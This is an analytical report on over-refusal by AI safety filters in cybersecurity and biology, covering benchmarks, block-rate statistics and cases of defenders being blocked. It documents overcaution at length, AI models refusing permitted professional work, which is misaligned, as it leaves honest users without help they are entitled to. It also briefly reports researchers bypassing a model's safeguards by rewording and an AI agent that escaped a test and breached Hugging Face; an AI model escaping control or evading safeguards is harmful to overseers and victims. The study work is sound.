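It is hard to call a filter wrong when policies differ. In one of the refuse-to-everyone themes, for example, the four strictest models answered between six and ten of the 12 prompts, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. Marshall and colleagues, who withhold the theme's name for safety, call this a blind spot. But the scores don't show whether the developers overlooked the subject or considered it and decided that it was less dangerous than SecureBio's experts think.

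### The safety margin

A developer may add a safety margin, blocking some requests that its policy would otherwise allow so that fewer attacks get through. For Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic says the margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual use and includes some benign requests. It says the margin also helps when a user finds a way around the filter, because the user may unlock only requests within the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says it accepted the extra blocks to make the model's other abilities widely available.

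An administrator might ask for help scanning their company's own public web servers. If the filter blocks the request because it falls in the margin, the developer intended that result, but the administrator would consider the block wrongful because the request was honest and the developer itself considers this kind of work low-risk. Reporting the block as a bug may not help, because the developer would have to build a classifier precise enough to need less margin or accept that more attacks will get through.

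### What a false-positive rate leaves out

The policy also determines which blocks a developer counts as mistakes. In its post on biology, Anthropic defines false positives as cases where the classifier fires on out-of-scope content, meaning content it isn't supposed to block under the policy. Dual-use research is in scope, so blocking an honest virologist's question about it is wrongful but doesn't count as a false positive.

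The same filter can have very different false-positive rates depending on which honest requests the developer counts. In an invented example, security professionals send 1,000 honest requests, of which 400 are benign, 300 low-risk and 300 high-risk. The filter blocks 20 of the benign requests, 150 of the low-risk ones and 290 of the high-risk ones. A developer that counts only benign requests would report a false-positive rate of 5% (20 of 400). Including low-risk requests raises the rate to 24% (170 of 700), and including all honest requests raises it to 46% (460 of 1,000).

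A developer could also cut its reported rate from 24% to 5% by declaring that the filter is meant to block low-risk requests, even though users would get no more answers than before.

Counting all blocks avoids this problem, though it doesn't separate honest users from attackers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version. The new version still deliberately blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, so people in those fields could see a much smaller drop in blocks.

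### Four hard cases

Suppose ransomware has locked a hospital's files, and its security team wants to know how the program works. Anthropic's July list treats taking malware apart as benign but prohibits modifying or debugging it, and analysts sometimes have to alter a sample before it will run on an isolated test machine. A scheme like BioTIER's would probably put this deeper analysis in the middle set, since a hospital can prove who it is. Anthropic has moved toward this approach for some of its other models. Its guide *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, lists malware analysis and incident response among the work that verified users can do with fewer interruptions. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a hospital under attack should have to be verified first.

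Suppose a bank's red team, staff who imitate attackers, wants to know whether the bank's antivirus software would notice a disguised program. Anthropic's list classes red teaming as high-risk dual use but evading antivirus software as prohibited, so the request fits both categories. The choice of category can decide whether the team ever gets help because, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approved defenders can have blocks on high-risk dual use lifted, while blocks on prohibited use stay in place for everyone. Under BioTIER's approach, the question would be whether evasion is dangerous enough to refuse even to a verified team. Anthropic's October guide lets verified red teams imitate attackers and develop offensive tools, and it is hard to see how they could do that work realistically without evading any defences.

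A company that makes live vaccines asks for help growing the pathogen. Fable 5 would send the company's virology questions to a weaker model, but BioTIER would divide its questions among three sets. Under BioTIER, models should always answer general questions about biological manufacturing. They should answer questions about passaging, which means growing a virus through repeated rounds so that it adapts, only for verified researchers. They should refuse all requests about producing pathogens at scale or about how weakened vaccine strains revert to their dangerous form, even though a vaccine maker has to understand reversion to prevent it. A biosecurity specialist might defend both restrictions because the same knowledge would help someone make a weapon. A vaccine developer might reply that the verified set exists for users like licensed manufacturers.

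Suppose a public health agency finds an unfamiliar virus in farm animals and wants to know whether it could cause a pandemic. Comparing the benefits to legitimate users and attackers, as Anthropic does in cybersecurity, gives no clear answer about whether to help. Health agencies often need such assessments and attackers rarely would, but a single attacker could use one to choose a pathogen. Marshall and colleagues would refuse everyone who asks for an assessment of pandemic potential. Their introduction gives the example of engineered organisms, and a rule limited to those would allow the agency's request, but their full taxonomy covers "any pathogen". They would also always answer basic questions about how fast diseases spread. Two careful people applying the same document could therefore classify the agency's request differently.

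### The objection from whole professions

Lists of restricted topics can shut out everyone in a line of work. Anthropic lists penetration testing in its high-risk category, so Fable 5 blocks the main part of a tester's job even when every client has given written permission.

A filter can also block more of a profession's work than the list calls for. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO that in initial testing, routine requests involving incident response, detection and basic forensics were rerouted from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Anthropic's list describes incident response as benign. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be reacting to the subject of cybersecurity instead of separating benign from malicious use. Lee's account was one person's early experience, without counts, but SC Media found that public reports from other security researchers appeared to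 confirm that Fable 5 blocked benign work. Anthropic had called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal".

One argument for using a list of refused uses is that a tester and an intruder may send the same words, and a filter that judged purpose would favour whoever told the more convincing story. A list at least lets the tester find out in advance what the model will refuse. Anthropic also says its block on high-risk work is temporary and will last until it can restrict access to only those people it has reason to trust. That change would help testers at established firms more than people without credentials.

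Developers could also draw finer distinctions within a topic, for example between explaining how something works and giving instructions for doing it. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions more often than other developers' models did. Allowing more explanations would help students, teachers and many researchers, but it would do little for penetration testers or laboratory virologists, who need practical help.

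### The objection that developers decide alone

The companies that sell the models also decide who may use their most sensitive abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so a user's access depends on the company's safeguards and whom it approves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that OpenAI was vetting researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. A wrongful block mostly harms the user, so a developer that fears the reaction to an attack has little reason to avoid being too strict, apart from the risk of losing customers.

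Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on its revised biology rules, and it and the US government jointly review applications to test the most critical infrastructure. But its post on the biology rules doesn't name the experts or describe what they disagreed about, and experts who are consulted don't necessarily get a vote. Publishing the policy may do more to limit the company's discretion. Because Anthropic has written down that incident response is benign, Lee and others can call a block on that work a mistake by the company's own standard.

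Instead, an independent body could decide which uses to allow. SecureBio developed BioTIER's taxonomy with outside groups including RAND, a policy research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Marshall and colleagues want developers to converge on a shared definition of dangerous biology, because their policies currently differ so much that only ten of the 398 restricted prompts were consistently refused by all 52 models. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398. A shared definition would make it harder for attackers to find a model that will answer, provided that the developers of open models adopted it too. Marshall and colleagues warn that it could also give every model the same blind spots. Models would also share mistaken restrictions, so a vaccine researcher whose work was misclassified could no longer get an answer by switching to another model.

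## Testing how often honest users are blocked

Once a developer has written down which requests its filter should allow, it can test how often the filter blocks them. An average over all traffic hides how often rare groups are blocked, so a useful test has to start by choosing a group and then measure the block rate for that group's requests.

### Building the test

The developer first lists the kinds of people whose requests resemble attacks, down to specific jobs. "Cybersecurity" is too broad a category, because a filter could allow every question about installing patches and block every question about malware. Incident responders and penetration testers need separate tests. Complaints will reveal some of the groups, but someone has to think of the others, such as people like the locked-out tenant.

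The next step is to collect real requests from members of each group. A developer can search its own logs, where its privacy rules allow, or ask responders for questions from past incidents with the clients' details removed. It should choose the requests without looking at how the filter handled them. A sample of complaints would consist mostly of blocked requests, and a sample from today's heavy users would leave out everyone who gave up on the product.

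Each honest request then needs a harmful partner that differs from it as little as possible. A tester might pair "explain how this malware hides from antivirus software" with a request to make the malware hide better. Without these partners, a filter that blocked nothing would get a perfect score. Questions whose harmful partner has the same wording, such as the one about persistence, belong on a separate list.

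Practitioners should label both halves of each pair without seeing the filter's decision. They should record separately whether an honest member of the profession would send the request and whether the policy allows an answer. If an honest professional would send a request that the policy doesn't allow the model to answer, the developer is blocking honest work on purpose, and separate labels keep that work in the count. Disputed requests, which Marshall and colleagues left out of BioTIER, should stay in the test, marked as disputed, because they include some of the cases where a filter most needs checking.

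The tester then runs every request several times, because a model may answer on one run and refuse on the next, and records which part of the system stopped each blocked request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged classifier blocks and model refusals separately for Anthropic's Opus 5 on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The classifier blocked 17.4% of them and the model itself refused 6.2%, so retraining the model alone would have left the larger problem in place. The tester should also record when the system falls back to a weaker model, because a grader who sees only that model's reply will mark the request as answered.

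### Earlier tests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early public test of over-refusal, has 250 handwritten safe prompts, many of which use alarming words in harmless senses, such as killing a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, such as killing a person. Two people read every answer. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. The test has since become too easy. When Jordan ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe prompts. A model can pass by learning to recognise harmless uses of alarming words, but this is little help to a virologist with legitimate questions about dangerous pathogens.

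*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) automated the writing of prompts to get a larger and harder test. One model generated harmful prompts and rewrote each as five harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused more of a separate set of harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

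Cui and colleagues also built a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, which is the source of Jordan's figures for Opus 5. It is useful for comparing models, but a 20% refusal rate on it doesn't mean that a model refuses 20% of anyone's real requests, because the prompts were chosen for having been refused. The labels are also imperfect. The developers estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote may be harmful. An error of that size hardly matters when models refuse a fifth of the prompts, but it would be far too large for measuring a block rate of 0.1%.

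Human annotators checked the 1,100 machine-written prompts in the *FalseReject* test set (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). This set too includes only prompts that at least one model had refused. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of them, and the models in Jordan (2026) still refused between 15.2% and 45.2%.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) also uses matched pairs, with 500 expert-written adversarial prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, and a harmless counterpart for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score on the adversarial prompts, 14.09 out of 100, but refused 21.8% of the harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 1.4% of the harmless prompts but had a risk score of 66.29. Publishing both numbers prevents a model from looking good just by refusing everything.

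However, the harmless prompts in these pairs are often about history or general education. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a request for an account of a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, and the adversarial prompt is a request for a version in which the robbers defeat modern security systems. A student might send the harmless prompt, but a consultant testing a bank's alarms would need something much closer to the adversarial one. Knight and colleagues also left out offensive cyber operations, partly because they could not separate the honest uses from the harmful ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a successor in English and Korean with 1,235 adversarial tasks, keeps the paired design.

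### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is a test for protein design, with 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same task but involve different proteins. In one set, the task is to design a binder, a protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target. The target is EGFR, a human protein, in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a *Staphylococcus* toxin that the US government restricts in the dual-use version. Fixed rules applied to public databases determined whether each prompt was labeled benign, borderline or dual-use.

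In May 2026 the team sent every prompt to 19 models, five times each, and had three AI judges from other companies sort the replies. The overall refusal rate ran from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These are the rates for seven of the models:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
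| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Weidener and colleagues work for a company that applies AI to biology and would gain from models that refuse less. Their results on the benign prompts are still hard to dismiss, because these prompts concern human proteins with no biosecurity flag, and three models refused more than half of them.

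Refusals depended on the task as well as the protein. Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of those to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues think the filtering responds to how directly someone could use the output to do harm, though they can't rule out a reaction to keywords. Because 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason, "safety policy", they read the results as describing Anthropic's whole service, including any classifiers in front of the model.

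A follow-up ran 36 of the prompts on five models with different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points. The other three models' rates changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly when the system prompt included an instruction to refuse if in doubt. A company that builds a product on one of those three models can change its block rate by adding one sentence to the system prompt, so it has to test its own configuration.

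The figures also go out of date when a developer changes its safeguards, as Google apparently did for Gemini 3.1 Pro between two runs of BioTIER.

### Refusing more and discriminating less

A test with both honest and harmful requests produces two refusal rates, and Youden's *J* combines them:

*J* = (share of should-refuse requests refused) − (share of should-answer requests refused)

A perfect filter has a *J* of 1, and a filter that refuses every request, or none, has a *J* of 0. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and 100 honest ones, and a filter refuses 90 of the harmful and 10 of the honest. Its *J* is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The developer then lowers the threshold, and the filter refuses 98 harmful requests and 60 honest ones. Total refusals rise from 100 to 158, but *J* falls to 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38, because the filter refuses only eight more harmful requests and 50 more honest ones.

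Similarly, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 more RefusalBench prompts than Opus 4.6, 21 of them benign, and *J* dropped from 0.667 to 0.234. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so a stricter version could add refusals only in the other two tiers. Kimi K2.6, which refused the most, had a *J* of 0.038. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, although six models refused more often.

*BioFirewall* (2026) gives refusal counts for some newer models that were asked to screen genetic sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of 100 benign sequences, for a *J* of 0.20. Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, respectively, for a *J* of 0.53. Sonnet refused slightly more often in total and distinguished the two groups much less well. But screening is defensive work, so an ideal assistant might have refused neither group, in which case a high *J* would not be a sign of good performance.

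*J* also gives the two error rates equal weight, which a developer may not want to do. With *r* for the base rate and *m* and *c* for the costs of a missed attack and a wrongful block, as before, let *T* be the refusal rate on harmful requests and *F* the rate on honest ones. The expected cost per request is

*r* · *m* · (1 − *T*) + (1 − *r*) · *c* · *F*

Ranking filters by *J* amounts to assuming that *r* · *m* equals (1 − *r*) · *c*. If RefusalBench's labels are correct, Grok misses 18.3% of the dual-use requests and Opus 4.6 misses none, but Opus refuses 30.3 percentage points more of the benign ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, Opus is the better choice when a missed attack does more than about 1,650 times as much harm as a wrongful block. A developer worried about pandemics could therefore reasonably choose Opus despite its lower *J*.

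### Whether to refuse the top tier

That comparison assumes a model should refuse every dual-use prompt, which is doubtful. Weidener and colleagues deliberately kept a legitimate research purpose in these prompts. Someone who designs a protein to bind to a *Staphylococcus* toxin may be making a treatment or a detector. The rules put the prompt in the top tier based on its target, regardless of what the researcher wanted to do to that target.

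Because the stated purpose is unverified, a developer could still reasonably refuse, and require verified access for all design work on restricted toxins. Refusal is easier to justify when the product itself would be dangerous. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), for instance, treats requests for toxic proteins as ones to refuse, and tests its filters separately on 300 harmless protein prompts. A general-purpose guard model blocked 11.3% of these, and a filter the researchers built for biology blocked 1.0%.

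If experts decided that models should answer all 47 of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, Grok's 81.7% would become a wrongful-block rate and Gemini's 17.0% would look much better. Weidener and colleagues partly address this with 15 additional prompts that explicitly ask for help making something more harmful and mention no defensive purpose. When these replace the dual-use tier in the formula, *J* rises from 0.132 to 0.922 for Gemini and from 0.064 to 0.889 for Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model. Grok still ranks first, and Opus 4.7 stays at 0.234 because its low score comes from refusing benign prompts.

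Weidener and colleagues prefer the original version because distinguishing prompts that differ only in their target is harder than recognising open malice. But few people would dispute the labels in the version with the 15 prompts, which seems more important for counting mistakes. Weidener and colleagues accept that judging which borderline refusals were justified would take independent experts, whom they did not use. The refusal rates on benign prompts don't depend on that judgement and are the study's most solid result.

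### How many requests a test needs

Suppose a filter blocks none of the honest requests in a test. If its true block rate is *b* and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no blocks in *n* requests is (1 − *b*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *b* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*b* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a filter blocks none of 50 requests from honest users, the true rate at which it blocks them could still be 6%. If it blocks none of 300, the rate could still be 1%. Showing that the rate for one group is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no blocks. One block among the 3,000 raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, and the test fails. A filter with a true rate of 0.05%, half the target, would pass this test only 22% of the time, so a developer that expects to pass needs a much better filter or a much larger test.

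A perfect score on a benchmark does not show that a filter never blocks honest users. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of "0.00%" for one model across all its benchmarks. One of these is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Blocking none of 164 problems is compatible with a true rate of 1.8%. That rate would also apply only to programming exercises, which differ from what an incident responder asks about.

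Running the same request several times doesn't replace testing new ones. Several models refused RefusalBench's 15 openly harmful prompts on all five runs. The study reports this as 75 out of 75, with a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100%, which treats the runs as independent. If a model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the test contains only 15 observations, and the model could fail to refuse nearly a fifth of such prompts. The effective number of observations is somewhere between 15 and 75. For the same reason, 3,000 questions from 30 responders provide less information than the same number from 3,000 responders.

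Developers can find 3,000 requests from some groups. If a service receives 10 million requests a day and one in 100,000 comes from an incident responder, 3,000 arrive in a month. At two minutes each, labelling them would take a practitioner 100 hours. There may not be 3,000 requests from tenants locked out of their homes, in which case the developer can only publish a looser bound, such as "no blocks in 60 requests, so the rate could be as high as 5%".

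Small tests are still good at finding large problems. If a filter blocks a fifth of responders' questions, a sample of 30 will almost certainly include at least one block. A developer without the budget to test 3,000 requests should therefore still test 30.

### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of harmful queries and produced no false positives. Anthropic took this as a sign that the system would not flag legitimate education, medicine or research. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) repeated the result without giving the size of the test.

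The test was small. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that it used more than 300 prompts, which Anthropic generated to avoid using private conversations. Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of 96.2%, and every error was a missed harmful prompt. Since the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, these must have made up about 73% of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). That leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts out of 300. The classifier blocked none of them, but with a sample that small, the true rate at which it blocks harmless prompts could still be nearly 4%.

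Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A model that summarises several flagged conversations together then correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. The company concluded that the classifier worked well in practice, but did not include a false-positive rate for real traffic in its announcement, so that rate cannot be compared with the one from the test.

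A larger set of invented prompts might not have helped. NNSA staff had checked that the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, so the labels were probably sound. But real users asked about things the test didn't cover, and developers can't write prompts about future news. The second step is encouraging evidence that context can correct such errors, at least when the classifier's flag leads to a review. A later correction is less useful to a responder whose answer stops halfway.

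### Who counts as answered

These tests also need a way to decide whether each reply is a refusal. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is easy but, as Knight and colleagues point out, a model may refuse in its first paragraph and comply in its second. Most of the recent tests use another model as the judge. On Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, one small model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether each harmless prompt was refused.

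The judges that score replies also make mistakes. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), the judge counted replies as engagement when they politely redirected the user to support services but withheld what the user had asked for. Redirecting was right because those prompts were harmful, but the same scoring mistake on honest prompts would hide wrongful blocks. In RefusalBench's follow-up test, a judge erred in the opposite direction. Of the replies it read, it labelled 58.1% as non-responsive, including long technical answers.

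Even a reasonable judge gives inconsistent results. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that judging the same answers again shifts the result by about one percentage point, ten times the 0.1% rate that a developer might hope to demonstrate. The developer can avoid this problem for classifier blocks by reading its own logs. For the model's refusals, people need to read every reply that the judge labels a refusal and a good sample of the rest.

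Partial answers are harder to label because their usefulness depends on what the user needed. FalseReject's "useful safety rate" counts a cautious partial answer as helpful. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 87.5% of the prompts but had a useful safety rate of 99.7%, so about one reply in eight was partial. The human graders in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) were stricter and counted an answer as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core information. The stricter rule suits the incident responder, who isn't helped by general advice about keeping software up to date.

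Counting incomplete replies along with refusals can nearly double the measured rate. Across all the models in RefusalBench, 20.0% of replies to benign prompts were refusals, and another 18.0% left out something substantive. The study also defines refusal inconsistently. Its methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive replies, while its main results count direct and indirect refusals. On the dual-use prompts, GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate is 31.0% by the first definition and 42.1% by the second.

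An average error rate can hide a high rate for one group, even when every label is right. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its filter wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average across seven test sets. The version built on a small Mistral model flagged none of the prompts in the mathematics and coding sets but 6.1% of those in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. None of the seven sets represents a profession that handles dangerous material.

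## What happens to security professionals and biologists

Real professionals might not send the prompts that researchers write by hand for tests. In cybersecurity, researchers have also used questions that defenders typed during an attack. The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition is an American contest in which teams of students keep a network running while professionals try to break into it. Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and model testing to AI developers, studied 2,390 exchanges from the competition, each with one question and one reply.

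The replies came from three models released in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the time (291 refusals). Everyone who asked was taking part in a sanctioned exercise, so every refusal was a wrongful block.

The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of questions about system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into. They refused 34.3% of questions about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about incident response, but none about analysing logs.

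### Topic more than vocabulary

Campbell and colleagues also searched the questions for 11 words that attackers often use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of questions that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the rest.

Single words can explain only a small part of the refusals, although that result looks like strong evidence that they set refusals off. The published percentages imply that about 118 of the 2,390 questions contained one of the words, and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 refusals, seven in eight, were for questions with none of them. For example, the hardening questions had the highest refusal rate, even though they contained no words like "malware", "exploit" and "breach". Campbell and colleagues put each question in the first category whose keywords it matched, and they checked for those words before they checked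 for hardening.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict which questions the models would refuse. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen refused question a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only whether a question contained an attack word or a claim of permission scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. Refused questions also resembled each other. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten questions closest in meaning to a refused one, and 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one.

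So the models seem to have reacted to the general subject of a question. If so, a defender probably won't get an answer by swapping "exploit" for a gentler word, nor will a developer fix the problem with a list of exempted words.

The published refusal rates are probably too high. A program counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially dangerous", which also appear in complete answers about security. When three of the researchers read 200 replies, they labelled 35% as refusals, while the program had labelled 50%. They describe their published rates as upper bounds. Scaling down the overall rate of 12.2% to match would give about 8.5%, but that estimate is unreliable because the program found refusals in half of the 200 replies and only an eighth of the full set. The overcount may also vary by topic, because an answer about an exploit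 is more likely to include a warning than an answer about log files. Some of the difference between 30.5% and 11.2% may therefore come from warnings counted as refusals.

### Saying that you have permission

A defender who expects a refusal might explain the situation, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side). In the competition, 21.8% of questions with phrases like this were refused, compared with 11.6% of questions without them. After a language model rewrote the questions to remove the phrases, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The highest rate in the study, 50.0%, was for questions that contained both an attack word and a claim of permission.

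Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. Mentioning permission may mark a request as one that needs permission. And because people trying to get around safeguards often pretend to be security researchers, the models may have learned during training to associate such claims with attacks.

Statistics can justify some suspicion of requests that claim permission. About 6% of the honest questions in the competition included one of the phrases. Suppose that half of attackers' requests include one, a figure invented for illustration, and that one request in 100 comes from an attacker. Then about 8% of the requests that include one come from attackers, eight times the rate among all requests.

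Anyone can claim to be a security professional or a biologist. If a model answered more readily after reading the claim, attackers would add it to every request. If the claim made the model more likely to refuse, attackers would leave it out, but honest users, who don't know how the filter works, would go on explaining themselves. The model would then block candid defenders and do little to stop attackers who have learned to omit the claim. Unless the developer can check the claim, ignoring it is probably better than counting it for or against the user.

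The evidence that a claim of permission makes refusal more likely is also thinner than the percentages suggest:

- The 50.0% rate seems to rest on about ten questions, five of which the models refused.
- The phrases that counted as signs of permission included "our network" and "defender". Defender is also the name of Microsoft's antivirus program, so someone asking how to configure it would have counted as claiming permission.
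- The rewriting reduced the number of refusals from about 30 to about 19. The paper describes this as rewriting refused prompts, and models sometimes answer on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. The researchers report no comparison with unchanged questions asked again, so some of the drop may be chance.

Nothing in the data suggests that claiming permission helped, and that alone is a problem for defenders. The problem could become worse for software agents. Campbell and colleagues point out that an agent's standing instructions will often say it is authorised to analyse threats, which might make all its requests look more suspicious.

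Nobody appears to have published a retest of the competition questions on current models. The closest substitute is *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents. It found that several newer models refuse harmless practice targets because of surface cues, yet most accept a stated authorisation that they cannot check. If this holds more widely, developers may have turned models that were too suspicious of such claims into models that are too trusting, without making them better at telling true claims from false ones.

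### Evidence that looks like an attack

When a model refuses to help, students in a contest can give up on the question and lose some points. During the July breach described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a refusal held up forensic work. The intruder was an autonomous AI agent, which Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* identifies as an unreleased OpenAI model that had broken out of a test. It left a log of more than 17,000 actions, which Hugging Face's security team wanted models to use to reconstruct the timeline, work out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

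The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, so the commercial models' safety filters blocked the requests. The models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Rewording the requests would hardly have helped, because the text that set off the filters was the evidence itself.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. It finished the analysis in hours and says such work would usually take days. Cisco Talos says the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't say by how long, so it is unknown how much harm the block did. The switch also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company's systems. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it benefits when people use them,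 but it also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Few organisations could have done the same. Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse, and to send refused requests automatically to a less restricted model they control. It acknowledges that running a model privately takes scarce chips, a large upfront payment and specialised staff. A small hospital has none of these. The Hugging Face case shows that refusals can delay real investigations, but neither Talos nor anyone else quoted here reports how often this happens.

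### Complaints and counts after the launch of Fable 5

The 2024 models had relatively light safeguards for cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 with much stricter ones in June 2026, and security researchers complained within days. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, who wrote that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, told TechCrunch that asking the model to write secure code triggered the safeguards.

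Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, saw the US government's report on how researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Moussouris told The Atlantic that the model had refused or helped with the same insecure code depending on how the researchers worded the request (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic brought the model back in July with an additional classifier, which interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that such coding and debugging "is the daily work of defense" and that most defenders would never qualify for the less restricted Mythos model.

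These are anecdotes. People who get an ordinary answer rarely post about it, and Luta Security sells help with managing vulnerabilities. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected results from companies that test models and ran into the same filter. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of them.

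Vals AI scored the model twice, once letting the weaker Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions and once counting each refusal as a failure. The overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science exam questions with known answers, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the filter must have stopped at least 37% of the questions.

The Agents' Last Exam results also give a rough idea of how much quality users lose in a fallback. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect difficulty. Even so, a researcher whose request fell back to the weaker model probably still got an answer, but a somewhat worse one.

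These figures all describe the filter as it was in June 2026. Anthropic has since loosened it, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity.

### Routine biology and hidden hazards

Biologists have made similar complaints. A biologist writing at bede.im reports that an earlier Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA and about what a *k*-mer is, a basic term for a short stretch of genetic sequence. The same week, it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Opus 5 answered the question about clinical samples that its successor, Opus 5.5, refused.

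In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well agents distinguish legitimate biology from dangerous biology when the danger is hard to see. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks, most with data files for the agent to inspect. They adapted 61 "routine" tasks from published research and invented 46 "red-team" tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard.

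In one routine task, the user asks for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom work. In one red-team task, the user asks how to produce and purify the protein described in an attached file. The user never says what the protein is, and only analyzing the file would show that it is a toxin.

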